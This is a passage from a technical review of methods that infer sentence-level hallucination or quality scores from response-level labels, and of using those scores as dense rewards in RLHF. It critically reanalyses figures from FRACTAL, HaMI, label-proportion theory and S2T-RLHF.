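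HaMI's loss doesn't rule this out. The full stop's hidden state reflects the whole sentence, so it can contain evidence that "Sydney" is false. Plain max pooling over the prefixes of mathematical solutions collapsed onto the last step for the same reason. The smoothness term would spread the score over neighbouring tokens but would not move the peak. Using the last token alone works nearly as well on short answers, which shows that such a solution is available, though not that HaMI learns it.

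Neither paper tests its detector against human span labels. Niu and colleagues show token scores for one hallucinated and one correct answer. In both, the highest scores fall on or near the words that answer the question. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work.

Tests of other detectors suggest that a model can be much better at judging whole answers than at locating the hallucinated text. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge without training it for the task. Its AUC-ROC was 0.888 for whole answers in RAGTruth, but only 0.638 for marking hallucinated characters in another dataset, PsiloQA. A smaller untrained judge, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.761 to 0.500. The datasets differ, so some of the drop may come from harder material. A judge may also detect that an answer is wrong but fail to mark the text as instructed.

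RAGTruth would allow a direct test. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, with the human span labels reduced to one label per response. Researchers could train HaMI on the same reduced labels and compare its token scores with the original spans. The comparison would need to allow for partial matches. *Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong, so a detector that flagged only the incorrect word would appear to have missed most of the error.

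### The first token of an error

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth's span labels to measure which tokens in an error are detectable. They recomputed the next-token probabilities of four language models for the responses those models had written, and used them to calculate signals such as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They compared these signals for the first, second and later tokens of each hallucinated span with those for tokens outside the spans.

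Entropy separated the first token of a hallucination from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUC-ROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later hallucinated tokens, every signal was only slightly better than guessing. Entropy is probably high when the model has to choose a city but low once it has written "Syd", because the rest of the name is then almost fixed. The first-token result is an average, and entropy's performance varied greatly from one response to another.

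If hidden states show the same pattern, as Snel and Oh expect but did not test, a MIL detector could achieve a low loss by marking only the start of each error. That would be enough to warn a reader, but the median error in these responses was six to eight tokens long, so the detector would miss most of the false text. HaMI's smoothness term would spread the mark further into the error, but also back into the correct text before it.

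But the mistake is not always at the start of a marked span. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give the example "born in 2002" in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, where only the final "02" may be wrong. They have Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date or citation in a text, so they don't rely on answer labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Their detector first learns to give every token in an entity the entity's label. Training then gradually shifts to a loss on the entity's highest-scoring token, which is MIL with a bag of only a few tokens.

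On long texts by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear version of this detector told false entities from true ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.87. It can therefore narrow an error down to a name or a date, which neither HaMI nor the max-pooling detector has been shown to do. But Obeso and colleagues also score each entity by its highest-scoring token in the test, so the result does not show whether the detector would pick "02" or "born".

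## How many gold labels these methods save

The main reason to infer sentence scores is to avoid paying for gold sentence labels. Makhija and colleagues make the boldest claim about this saving in the abstract of the FRACTAL paper, reporting up to 93% of a fully supervised model's performance with around 10% of the gold labels. Both numbers come from MultiSpanQA, a dataset of passages that may or may not contain the answer to a question, and both make the saving look larger than it is.

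### What the 93% and the 10% measure

The 10% is the number of response-level labels divided by the number of sentences. MultiSpanQA has about 5,000 training passages and 47,000 training sentences, so there are 10.6% as many passage labels as sentence labels. This figure depends only on the length of the passages, so it would be the same if FRACTAL had learned nothing. If the passages were twice as long, it would fall to about 5%, even though the problem would be harder.

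The 93% is FRACTAL's AUC-ROC of 0.687 divided by the supervised model's 0.734. But guessing has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, so random scores would already earn 68% on this measure. It is more informative to ask how much of the supervised model's gain over guessing FRACTAL achieves, which is (0.687 − 0.5)/(0.734 − 0.5), or 80%. The table repeats this calculation with the paper's scores for the other datasets. (FiRA is missing because the paper reports only its average errors.)

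| Dataset | Response labels ÷ sentences | FRACTAL ÷ supervised | Guessing ÷ supervised | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 10.6% | 93.6% | 68% | 80% |
| AquaMuSe | 22.2% | 92.8% | 57% | 83% |
| PRM800K | 14.8% | 91.0% | 77% | 61% |
| WikiCatSum | 21.5% | 77.4% | 60% | 43% |
| QA-Feedback | 14.9% | 82.4% | 77% | 24% |

The simple ratio overstates a method's performance most when the supervised model is weak. It ranks QA-Feedback above WikiCatSum, although FRACTAL barely beats guessing on QA-Feedback.

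The 80% for MultiSpanQA is also imprecise. FRACTAL's scores varied so much across its ten runs that they are consistent with anything from about 63% to 97%. Variation between runs makes the 83% for AquaMuSe much less uncertain, but there the number of response labels is 22% of the number of sentence labels. The best-supported claim is therefore that FRACTAL achieves about five sixths of the gain with about a fifth as many labels, on one dataset of artificially altered summaries.

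### Spending the same number of labels on sentences

A developer who can collect 5,000 labels needs to know whether to label responses or sentences. Comparing FRACTAL with a model that had ten times as many labels doesn't answer this, but an experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. Makhija and colleagues trained the supervised model on a random 20% of the sentences, then trained FRACTAL on the same gold labels plus the response labels.

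| Dataset | Response labels | Sentence labels (20%) | AUC-ROC, response labels only | AUC-ROC, 20% of sentences | AUC-ROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 5,000 | 9,400 | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.691 |
| PRM800K | 98,000 | 132,600 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| WikiCatSum | 45,000 | 41,800 | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.662 |
| QA-Feedback | 14,000 | 18,800 | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.585 |

Labelling only a fifth of the sentences works well on its own, reaching 88% to 93% of the fully supervised score across the four datasets by the paper's own ratio. The 93% is on WikiCatSum, where FRACTAL reaches 77% with slightly more labels. Labelling the remaining four fifths adds only 0.06 to 0.08 to the AUC-ROC, so simply labelling fewer sentences achieves much of the apparent saving from inference.

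PRM800K gives the best evidence for response labels. FRACTAL ties with the partly supervised model there, so 98,000 labels on whole solutions were as useful as 132,600 labels on steps, and each solution label replaced about 1.4 step labels. On MultiSpanQA, FRACTAL is ahead with roughly half as many labels, but the lead is only about 1.4 times its standard error. On the other two datasets, the sentence labels give clearly better results. Additional supervised results for 5%, 10% and 40% of the sentences would give a full curve showing how many gold labels each response label replaces.

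The result on WikiCatSum is worse than it should be. The response labels on that dataset follow the minimum rule exactly, so every sentence in a summary labeled "supported" is supported. Half of the training summaries have that label, so some 22,500 response labels provide the correct labels of about 100,000 sentences. FRACTAL therefore had more than twice as many exact sentence labels as the model trained on 20% of the sentences, but all of them were for supported sentences. Its only information about unsupported sentences was that each altered summary contained at least one, whereas the other model had gold examples of both kinds.

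### How extra labels can make a model worse

On WikiCatSum, adding 45,000 response labels to the gold labels lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.773 to 0.662. Makhija and colleagues do not explain the drop. Extra correct information would not hurt an ideal learner, which could ignore it, but their training procedure gives the model no way to ignore the response labels.

The hybrid model minimises a weighted sum of a gold-label loss, the bag loss and the priors. On this dataset, the bag loss alone ranks sentences slightly worse than guessing, and so does the similarity prior, so any weight on those two terms pulls the model away from the gold labels. The final retraining on pseudo-labels can make this worse, because it presumably includes the four fifths of sentences without gold labels, so inferred labels outnumber gold ones by four to one.

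For example, suppose a certain kind of sentence is unsupported 60% of the time. A hundred gold labels would give an estimate of about 60%, with a standard error of five percentage points. Now add 400 pseudo-labels from a model that marks only 30% of such sentences as unsupported. The pooled estimate falls to 36%, and a model trained on the pooled labels would treat these sentences as supported. More pseudo-labels of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

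Giving the gold labels more weight should help. If they had all the weight and the model weren't retrained on pseudo-labels, the hybrid model would be identical to the supervised one and would again score about 0.773. The paper doesn't list the weights for this experiment, so the drop may be due more to poor tuning than to any limit of response labels.

On the other datasets, adding response labels to the gold labels improved results or at least did no visible harm. The gain on MultiSpanQA was 0.033, nearly three times its standard error. The gains on PRM800K and QA-Feedback were under 0.01 and could be due to chance.

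### What one response label is worth in theory

*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically how many labels a model needs when each label is an average. Instances are grouped at random into bags of size k, and the model must learn to predict single instances from only the share of positives in each bag. The error β is the amount by which the model's average squared error exceeds that of the best candidate model.

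Up to constants and logarithms, a learner needs about k/β instances if the candidates include the true probabilities. These fill 1/β bags, so it needs about 1/β bag labels. If the candidates don't include the true probabilities, the requirements can rise to k/β² instances and 1/β² bag labels. A learner that saw the label of every instance would also need about 1/β labels in the first case and 1/β² in the second.

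For example, with ten sentences per bag and an error of 0.01, the first case requires about 100 labels whether we label bags or single sentences, even though 100 bags contain 1,000 sentences.

The bag size drops out because longer bags add signal and noise at the same rate. If two candidate models predict the same number of positives overall, but their predictions for a single sentence differ by β in mean square, their predicted counts over a random bag of k sentences differ by about √(kβ), because their disagreements partly cancel. The true count varies by chance by about √(kv), where v is the variance of a single label. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore kβ/(kv) = β/v, the same as for one labelled sentence. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in a case like this, so a better loss would not change the conclusion.

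Response labels are more useful when the two models disagree about how common positives are. If their overall shares of positives differ by Δ, about 1/Δ² sentences are enough to tell which model is right, however the sentences are grouped. A difference of ten percentage points therefore needs about 100 sentences, which take 100 sentence labels or ten labels on responses of ten sentences each. A label on a response of k sentences can thus be worth k sentence labels for learning how many sentences are good, but only about one for learning which ones.

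Getting even this much out of a bag label requires the right loss. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use

L = k · [(α − p) − (h̄ − μ)]² + (μ − p)²,

where α is the share of positives in the bag and h̄ is the model's average prediction for it, while p and μ are the same two averages over all the data. (The theorem uses a version that discards bags with extreme values.) In random bags, the expected value of the first term equals the variance of the model's error on a single instance. The second term is the square of its average error. Together they make up the mean squared error on single instances, even though nobody has seen a single instance's label.

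Ordinary proportion matching with a squared loss, (α − h̄)², has the same two parts, but the first is only 1/k as large. The first part rewards a model for telling instances apart, so its smaller size helps explain why proportion matching so easily produces the same prediction for every instance. In tests on images and tabular data, with bags of up to 512 instances, the new loss gave the highest accuracy at every bag size, and the older methods were much less accurate on large bags.

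*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to cross-entropy, more than two classes, and bags of different sizes. If the bag label gives the number of instances in each class, the number of classes often has no effect on the guarantee. But if the classes are grades and the label gives only the average grade, the error bound grows with the square of the number of grades.

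### Where real responses depart from the theory

Both papers' guarantees require instances to be grouped into bags at random. Sentences in a response answer the same question, come from the same writer and follow from one another, so neither guarantee applies to them.

Suppose that even the best model's errors have a correlation of 0.1 between sentences in the same response, perhaps because some writers are careless throughout. In a ten-sentence response, this multiplies the variance of the noise by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so by the signal-to-noise argument a learner needs nearly twice as many response labels. Correlation can also help when two candidate models tend to disagree in the same direction about all the sentences in a response. Their disagreements then add up instead of cancelling, and a response label is worth more than one sentence label. If the disagreements cancel exactly in every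 response, no number of response labels can separate the two models.

The theory also doesn't cover the minimum and maximum rules, which most of the tasks in the FRACTAL paper use. Under the minimum rule, the value of a response label depends heavily on how often responses pass. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, a ten-sentence response passes 60% of the time. A pass means all ten sentences are sound, so each response label determines six sentence labels on average. If the chance is 30%, only 3% of responses pass, and each response label determines 0.3 sentence labels on average. A fail adds a little more information, but response labels still lose value as responses get longer or worse.

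### What the labels cost

If a response label is worth about one sentence label, it saves money only when judging a whole response costs less than labelling one of its sentences. Few papers report prices, but Wu and colleagues report paying about $1.65 on average for either marking up one answer or comparing four.

Marking up 2,835 answers at that price cost about $4,700 and produced 15,438 labels on sub-sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, or about 30 cents per label. The $4,700 also paid for labels on factual errors and missing information. The comparisons cost about the same in total and produced 14,981 preferences, not counting ties, at about 31 cents each. So a preference cost about as much as a sentence label and, judging by the 20% experiment, was less useful for scoring sentences. However, the two papers report different numbers of sentence labels.

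These prices also allow a rough comparison for pass-or-fail labels. An annotator who compared four answers in six minutes spent a minute and a half on each, which comes to 41 cents. If a careful pass-or-fail judgement takes as long, it costs the same. Marking up an answer costs $1.65 and gives labels for about 5.4 sub-sentences. The table shows what $1,650 would buy. The two lower prices are illustrative assumptions.

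| Price of one response label | Response labels | Sentence labels for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 41 cents (careful human judgement) | 4,000 | 5,400 |
| 10 cents (quick human rating) | 16,500 | 5,400 |
| 1 cent (automatic check) | 165,000 | 5,400 |

The break-even price is about 30 cents, so at 41 cents a developer would do better to buy sentence labels. Longer responses don't obviously improve the case for response labels. To be worth buying, a response label for a 20-sentence response would have to cost less than a twentieth as much as labeling every sentence, yet an annotator still has to read all 20 sentences to judge the response properly. A quick rating is cheaper but more likely to miss an error.

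These methods save the most when response-level labels already exist, as customers' star ratings do, or when a program such as an answer checker can produce them for almost nothing. On PRM800K, training on 132,600 step labels only matched FRACTAL. Those labels would cost about $40,000 at 30 cents each, and probably more, because annotators who can judge competition mathematics are scarce. The 98,000 solution labels would be almost free if an answer checker supplied them.

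Labelling a randomly chosen fifth of the sentences takes more than a fifth of the work of labelling them all, since the annotator has to read the question, the source and perhaps the rest of the response for every sentence. Labelling all the sentences in a fifth of the responses would require less reading per label, but sentences from the same response tend to be similar, so the model may learn less from them. Makhija and colleagues tested only the random choice.

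### Gold labels that the count leaves out

A method that trains only on response labels may still use gold sentence labels for other purposes, such as choosing its settings. Makhija and colleagues searched over at least 330 combinations of loss weights and learning rates for each dataset.

If they chose among these by sentence-level scores, they used many gold labels. They trained on 75% of PRM800K's training data, or 663,000 labelled steps, and set aside 10% for validation. The validation set should therefore contain about 88,000 labelled steps, nearly as many as the 98,000 solution labels. For FiRA, the same arithmetic gives about 13,600 validation sentences, compared with 18,000 labelled paragraphs. In that case, a developer who copied the procedure would save far fewer gold labels than the headline figure.

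A smaller validation set might do, though how small depends on the differences that the developer needs to detect. With 500 gold labels, half of them positive, an AUC-ROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.025. The gap between FRACTAL and the plain bag loss on PRM800K is only 0.031. With 5,000 labels the standard error falls to about 0.008. (Testing two models on the same sentences reduces the uncertainty in their difference somewhat.)

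Tuning on response labels doesn't remove the need for gold sentence labels, since the settings that predict whole responses best often don't score sentences best. MILNET also used gold labels to set its cut-offs, the weakest-link method used them to set its temperature, and the entailment prior used existing labels of a similar kind. Gold labels are also needed to test whether the sentence scores are any good. FRACTAL's test sets contain between 2,500 and 20,400 labelled sentences.

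These methods reduce the number of gold labels needed for training. For a new task, a developer would still realistically need at least several hundred gold sentence labels to check the scores, and several thousand to compare settings as well.

### Asking an AI judge to label the sentences

A developer who cannot afford human sentence labels can also ask an AI model to label each sentence directly. In 2023, Wu and colleagues left open whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace their annotators. An AI judge needs neither response labels nor an aggregation function, and it can read each sentence in context.

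The FRACTAL paper contains an early test of this, because its entailment scorer is an AI model that scores single sentences. Without any of the developer's own labels, the scorer achieves 56% of the supervised model's gain over guessing on MultiSpanQA, 78% on AquaMuSe and 42% on WikiCatSum. FRACTAL achieves 80%, 83% and 43%. On the two summary datasets, AquaMuSe and WikiCatSum, the scorer therefore achieves most of FRACTAL's gain without any response labels.

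Newer judges are much better, at least in mathematics. Even allowing for the different datasets, the untrained judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested ranked steps far better than FRACTAL's supervised model, so few developers who could use such a judge would now train a small model from answer checks. They would also have less reason to use Monte Carlo labels, which require many continuations for every step.

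The evidence is more mixed for factual claims. In a small check by Obeso and colleagues, Claude's labels for names, dates and citations agreed with a human annotator's 84% of the time. But Parchiev and colleagues tested untrained judges and found them poor at locating hallucinated text.

Collecting more labels can make up for a judge's random mistakes fairly cheaply. If 16% of its labels are wrong at random, the visible difference between a good model and a bad one shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.16, or 68%, of its true size. About 1/0.68², or 2.2, such labels then provide as much information as one correct label. If a judge charged one cent to label all the sentences in a response (again an assumed price), the extra labels would cost almost nothing compared with $1.65 for a human. More labels would not correct a systematic mistake, such as always accepting irrelevant background information, because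 the judge would keep repeating it.

An AI judge's labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong things. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, studied this with about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for how well they suited a prompt. An AI model called PaLI scored each image on eight qualities, such as distortion and photorealism, and a related method scored four aspects of how well the image matched the prompt. One type of reward model learned to predict these scores and then combined them to predict the human rating, while the other learned to predict the human rating directly.

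The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the two-stage model did, both with the same number of training images and with the same budget. The budget comparison assumes that every label costs the same, which is unfair to AI labels. The finer labels did help in an artificial task where the researchers knew which attributes determined the rating. Collins and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the direct model's advantage on people's ratings, including the way they averaged ratings given for different uses of an image. The twelve scores may also have left out some of what people cared about, and the two-stage model predicted the rating from those scores alone.

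The study concerns attributes of whole images, so it provides little evidence about how well AI judges can locate a faulty sentence. But the same problem could arise with text. A judge might label every sentence correctly for factual accuracy while users reject the responses for being condescending. Response labels from those users would reveal the mismatch, because the aggregated sentence labels would not predict them. This check needs far fewer response labels than training does, but it works only for errors that change the verdict on a whole response.

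## Reinforcement learning with inferred sentence scores

In RLHF, sentence scores are mainly used as rewards. Their agreement with gold sentence labels doesn't fully determine how well they work as rewards, because a weak scorer can still improve training and a language model can learn to exploit a good one.

### From sentence scores to updates

In ordinary RLHF, the last token of a response receives the whole reward. With sentence scores, the last token of each sentence receives that sentence's score. Wu and colleagues define the reward for token t as

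r_t = Σ w_k · R_k − β · log( P(t) / P₀(t) ).

The sum covers every score assigned at that token. Several scorers may rate the same sentence, such as one for facts and one for relevance, and each has a weight w_k. The sum is zero in the middle of a sentence. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. P(t) is the probability the model in training assigns to the token, and P₀(t) is the probability the starting model assigns to it. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.11.

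Wu and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes a token more likely if its *advantage* is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage measures how much better the rewards turned out than a second network, the value model, had predicted:

A_t = Σ (γλ)^(t′ − t) · [ r_t′ + γ · V(t′ + 1) − V(t′) ].

The sum runs over token t and all later tokens t′. V(t) is the value model's prediction, made just before token t, of the rewards still to come. The setting γ discounts distant rewards, and λ controls how far past token t the calculation extends.

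Suppose a response has three sentences with scores of 1, −1 and 1, and the value model predicts 0.5 for each sentence still to come. The table gives the advantage of each sentence's last token, without the drift penalty and with γ set to 1. In the third column, the response gets a single reward of 1 at the end, which is the sum of its scores. The value model in that column predicts 1.5 throughout because it has not learned to detect errors.

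| Sentence | Score | One final reward (λ = 1) | Sentence rewards (λ = 1) | Sentence rewards (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Third | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one final reward, training discourages all three sentences equally. With sentence rewards and λ = 1, training no longer penalizes the third sentence for the second, but it still penalizes the first, because the first sentence's advantage includes all later rewards. With λ = 0, training rewards or penalizes each sentence only for itself. Developers can choose a value in between, which also passes part of a sentence's reward back to its earlier tokens.

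With a perfect value model, the placement of the reward would not matter in this example. Given a single final reward, the model would raise its prediction from 1.5 to 2 after the good first sentence, then lower it to 0.5 after the bad second one. The changes in its predictions would be 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, the same as in the last column. Sentence rewards therefore provide information that the value model would otherwise have to learn from final rewards.

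### What gold sentence labels achieved

Inferred scores are substitutes for gold sentence labels, so the results that Wu and colleagues got with gold labels in 2023 are a natural benchmark. They trained three reward models on the human annotations in QA-Feedback. The first gave each sub-sentence −1 if it predicted irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and +1 otherwise. The second did the same for factual errors in each sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole response. Wu and colleagues weighted the three rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and started reinforcement learning from the T5-large model that had written the annotated answers.

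| Training | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Preference rewards | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

ROUGE measures how much wording a response shares with a reference answer. The scores in the other three columns come from the reward models used to train the last model, so they are biased towards it. Human annotators confirmed the pattern on 200 test questions, finding fewer errors of both kinds in the fine-grained model's answers than in those of the model trained with preference rewards. They judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%.

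The annotators preferred the fine-grained model on overall quality in 30.5% of comparisons (61 questions) and the preference-trained model in 24.5% (49 questions), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models also learned from different information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding each sentence.

Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic text did isolate it. Sentence rewards lowered toxicity more than a single reward did, and kept the text more natural. Perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better, was 9.58 before training, 9.77 with sentence rewards and 11.75 with a single reward.

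### Training on FRACTAL's scores

Makhija and colleagues tested FRACTAL's scores as rewards on two datasets. On QA-Feedback, they used Wu and colleagues' training setup but replaced the human relevance labels with predictions from a FRACTAL model trained only on preferences. This trial was unlikely to show a benefit, because relevance was the one category in which human labels had not improved on the starting model, and FRACTAL's scores on this dataset were barely better than guessing.

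The paper is also unclear about whether the rewards for facts and completeness were kept. If they were, the FRACTAL run still relied on human labels for two of its three rewards, and any advantage over preference training could have come from those.

The trial appears in both versions of the FRACTAL paper, with different results. The table compares their ROUGE scores with Wu and colleagues'.

| Source | Preference rewards | Human fine-grained labels | FRACTAL labels |
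|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 49.84 | 49.93 | not tested |
| FRACTAL, 2024 version | 48.96 | 49.12 | 49.04 |
| FRACTAL, 2025 version | 42.847 | not reported | 43.221 |

In the 2024 version, Makhija and colleagues give 48.96 for the preference-trained model, exactly the score Wu and colleagues reported for their model before reinforcement learning. This could be a coincidence, but if the 2024 baseline was the starting model, the comparison doesn't test FRACTAL against preference training. FRACTAL's 49.04 is also lower than the 49.84 that Wu and colleagues achieved with preferences.

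The 2025 scores are about six points lower, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the language model was smaller, since the 2025 version reports training T5-base. Another is that the questions were different. Wu and colleagues' starting model scored only 43.13 on the development questions, although Makhija and colleagues say they used the test set.

FRACTAL leads by 0.374 points in the 2025 version, four times the lead of gold labels over preferences in Wu and colleagues' study, which is a reason to suspect noise. Small changes in settings also have larger effects than FRACTAL's lead. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, ROUGE fell by 0.94.

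The 2025 version adds a comparison in which an AI judge, Claude 3 Opus, picked the more relevant of two answers. The paper presents this as evidence that sentence scores help, but in its table the judge favoured the preference-trained model on 62.731% of questions and the FRACTAL-trained model on 37.269%. The two numbers may be swapped. If they aren't, the result contradicts the paper's claim and is unlikely to be due to chance, because a share of 62.731% requires at least 271 questions, which would split 170 to 101.

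The second trial, which appears only in the 2025 version, looks much better. On PRM800K, final-answer accuracy rose from 18.93% with a single reward per solution to 24.17% with FRACTAL's step scores. The paper gives no error bars for either trial. If the test had 500 problems, the 5.2-point difference would be about twice its standard error, not counting variation between training runs.

T5-base has only about 220 million parameters, so even 18.93% is surprisingly high for competition mathematics. The Mistral model in *Math-Shepherd* was about thirty times larger and reached 33.0% on MATH after reinforcement learning. Claude 3 Opus also graded T5-base's answers, and accepting some wrong ones would inflate both T5-base scores.

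If the gain is real, it came from a scorer with an AUC-ROC of only 0.593 on individual steps. Some of it might come from giving rewards more often. Giving every step an equal share of the solution's reward, or shuffling FRACTAL's scores among the steps, would help test this, but Makhija and colleagues report neither control.

They concede that implicit process rewards may work better in training. Other researchers have used these rewards with newer, stronger language models. An appendix compares the designs of the two methods but reports no experiments that test them against each other.

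### The same scores, separate or combined

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* tests inferred scores more cleanly. Its reward model learns only from preferences between whole responses, and a sentence's score is the change in the reward model's output from before the sentence to after it. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

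The training uses no value model. A token's advantage is the weighted sum of the sentence rewards from that token to the end of the response, minus the drift penalties over the same tokens. This corresponds to λ = 1 with no predicted value subtracted, so a low reward for a later sentence still lowers the advantage of tokens in earlier ones.

For comparison, they trained other models with the rewards in the table. DeepSeek-V3 judged these models' answers against the sentence-trained model's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions. Win rates above 50% mean the sentence-trained model did better. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

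| Opponent | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Response-level reward model | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Same sentence scores, combined into one final reward | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Response-level reward model, split by sentence | 76.5 | 59.5 |

The fourth row is the most informative because both models learned from the same scorer and differed only in where the reward was placed. The model trained with separate rewards won 55.8% of comparisons, about three standard errors above 50%. With length control, its win rate falls to 53.4%, slightly less than two standard errors above 50%. Separate rewards also raised the combined response score faster during training.

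With length control, the win rate against the response-level reward model falls from 58.5% to 51.4%, so much of the lead seems to come from longer answers. The standard errors account only for the number of prompts, not for variation between training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different result.

Still, compared with FRACTAL's QA-Feedback trial, this is better evidence that scores inferred from preferences can improve a language model. It does not show that the scores correctly identify good and bad sentences.

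### Dividing a fixed reward

The other way to get sentence rewards is to keep an ordinary response-level reward model and divide its score among the parts of the response, so that the shares add up to the original score. This requires no new labels or reward model. The methods differ in how they choose the shares.

RED sets each token's reward to the change in the reward model's score from adding that token to the response so far. The last row of the table shows the result of a similar method at the sentence level. Qiu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on the response up to the end of each sentence and used the changes in its score as rewards. The resulting model lost 76.5% of comparisons, almost as many as the starting model. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to errors in scoring incomplete responses with a reward model trained on complete ones.

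It is a little surprising that such errors do so much damage, because in basic policy-gradient training (the family PPO belongs to), even meaningless running scores would leave the average update correct. When the rewards are changes in a running score, their sum from any sentence onwards equals the final score minus the running score just before that sentence. The subtracted score depends only on earlier text, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. But meaningless running scores would make individual updates noisier, and a limited training run may not average the noise away. PPO-style training also clips large updates, which can add bias.

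Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes the same criticism of scoring incomplete responses and describes an alternative called SCAR. SCAR divides the reward among sentences using *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. A sentence's Shapley value is how much the score changes when we add that sentence, averaged over every possible order of adding the sentences one at a time. The values always add up to the full gain.

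Calculating them exactly requires a score for every subset of sentences, or 1,024 scores for a ten-sentence response. Many of those subsets leave gaps in the text, so the reward model may still have to score texts unlike those it was trained on.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these methods, which changes one sentence at a time and always scores a complete response.

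1. Replace each sentence with several alternatives and record how the reward model's score for the whole response changes.
2. Use regression to relate these changes to changes in the sentence's embedding. This gives each sentence an influence vector, v_i.
3. Calculate a positive number u_i for each sentence from all the influence vectors, using equations based on Nash bargaining, another rule for dividing a joint gain.
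4. Give sentence i the share R · u_i / Σ u_j, where R is the reward for the whole response.
5. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens. A small network chooses the token weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

If R is 2 and three sentences have values u of 1, 3 and 1, for example, their shares are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4.

Chen and colleagues argue for scoring sentences first because people judge responses by claims and other units of meaning, not by tokens. They say that dividing a noisy reward directly among tokens can amplify the noise.

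### How well the division works

Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with S2T-RLHF and compared it with models trained by other methods. One of these methods, ABC, divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. The table shows how often the S2T-RLHF model's answers won and lost according to two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the reward model RM-Gemma-7B. The remaining comparisons were ties.

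| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini: wins / losses (%) | RM-Gemma-7B: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0 / 36.5 | 51.1 / 39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 / 38.0 | 48.7 / 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 / 43.1 | 45.8 / 44.1 |
| S2T-RLHF, sentence shares only | 54.5 / 35.4 | 49.5 / 44.6 |
| S2T-RLHF, token shares only | 48.6 / 41.6 | 52.2 / 43.5 |

S2T-RLHF clearly outperforms ordinary RLHF. Its lead over SCAR is small, at 5.0 points with one judge and 1.7 with the other. RM-Gemma-7B may share some faults with RM-Gemma-2B, the smaller model that supplied the training reward.

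The fourth row does not fit well with the argument for sentence-level rewards. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the full method beat the sentence-only version by slightly more than it beat ordinary RLHF. This indirect comparison suggests that dividing the reward by sentence did not by itself improve answer quality, though RM-Gemma-7B's figures are more favorable to the sentence-only version.

The case for sentence-level division rests more on stability. Chen and colleagues report that token-only division was more prone to early instability than sentence-level division under aggressive training settings. The extra computation comes mainly from scoring the altered responses.

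### A useful share need not be a true score

Suppose a response consists of two sentences that state the same correct fact, and the reward model gives 1 to either sentence alone and 1 to both together.

| Way of scoring | First sentence | Second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of each sentence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in score from left to right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

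All three rows are reasonable, but only the first indicates whether each sentence is true. The second discourages repetition, which a developer may well want, and the third splits the credit because the sentences are interchangeable. A developer who used the second or third row to flag false sentences would flag true ones.

S2T-RLHF's shares are even less like sentence scores. Every u_i is positive, so every share has the same sign as the total. If a mostly good answer has a positive reward, a false sentence in it also gets a positive share.

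A false sentence's share can even be the largest. When the influence vectors are at right angles, the bargaining equations make u_i equal to the length of v_i. That length measures how much replacing the sentence would change the reward, not whether the sentence helps or hurts, so a false sentence can have a long influence vector. If the influence vectors point in opposing directions, the equations can reduce a sentence's share, but they never make it negative.

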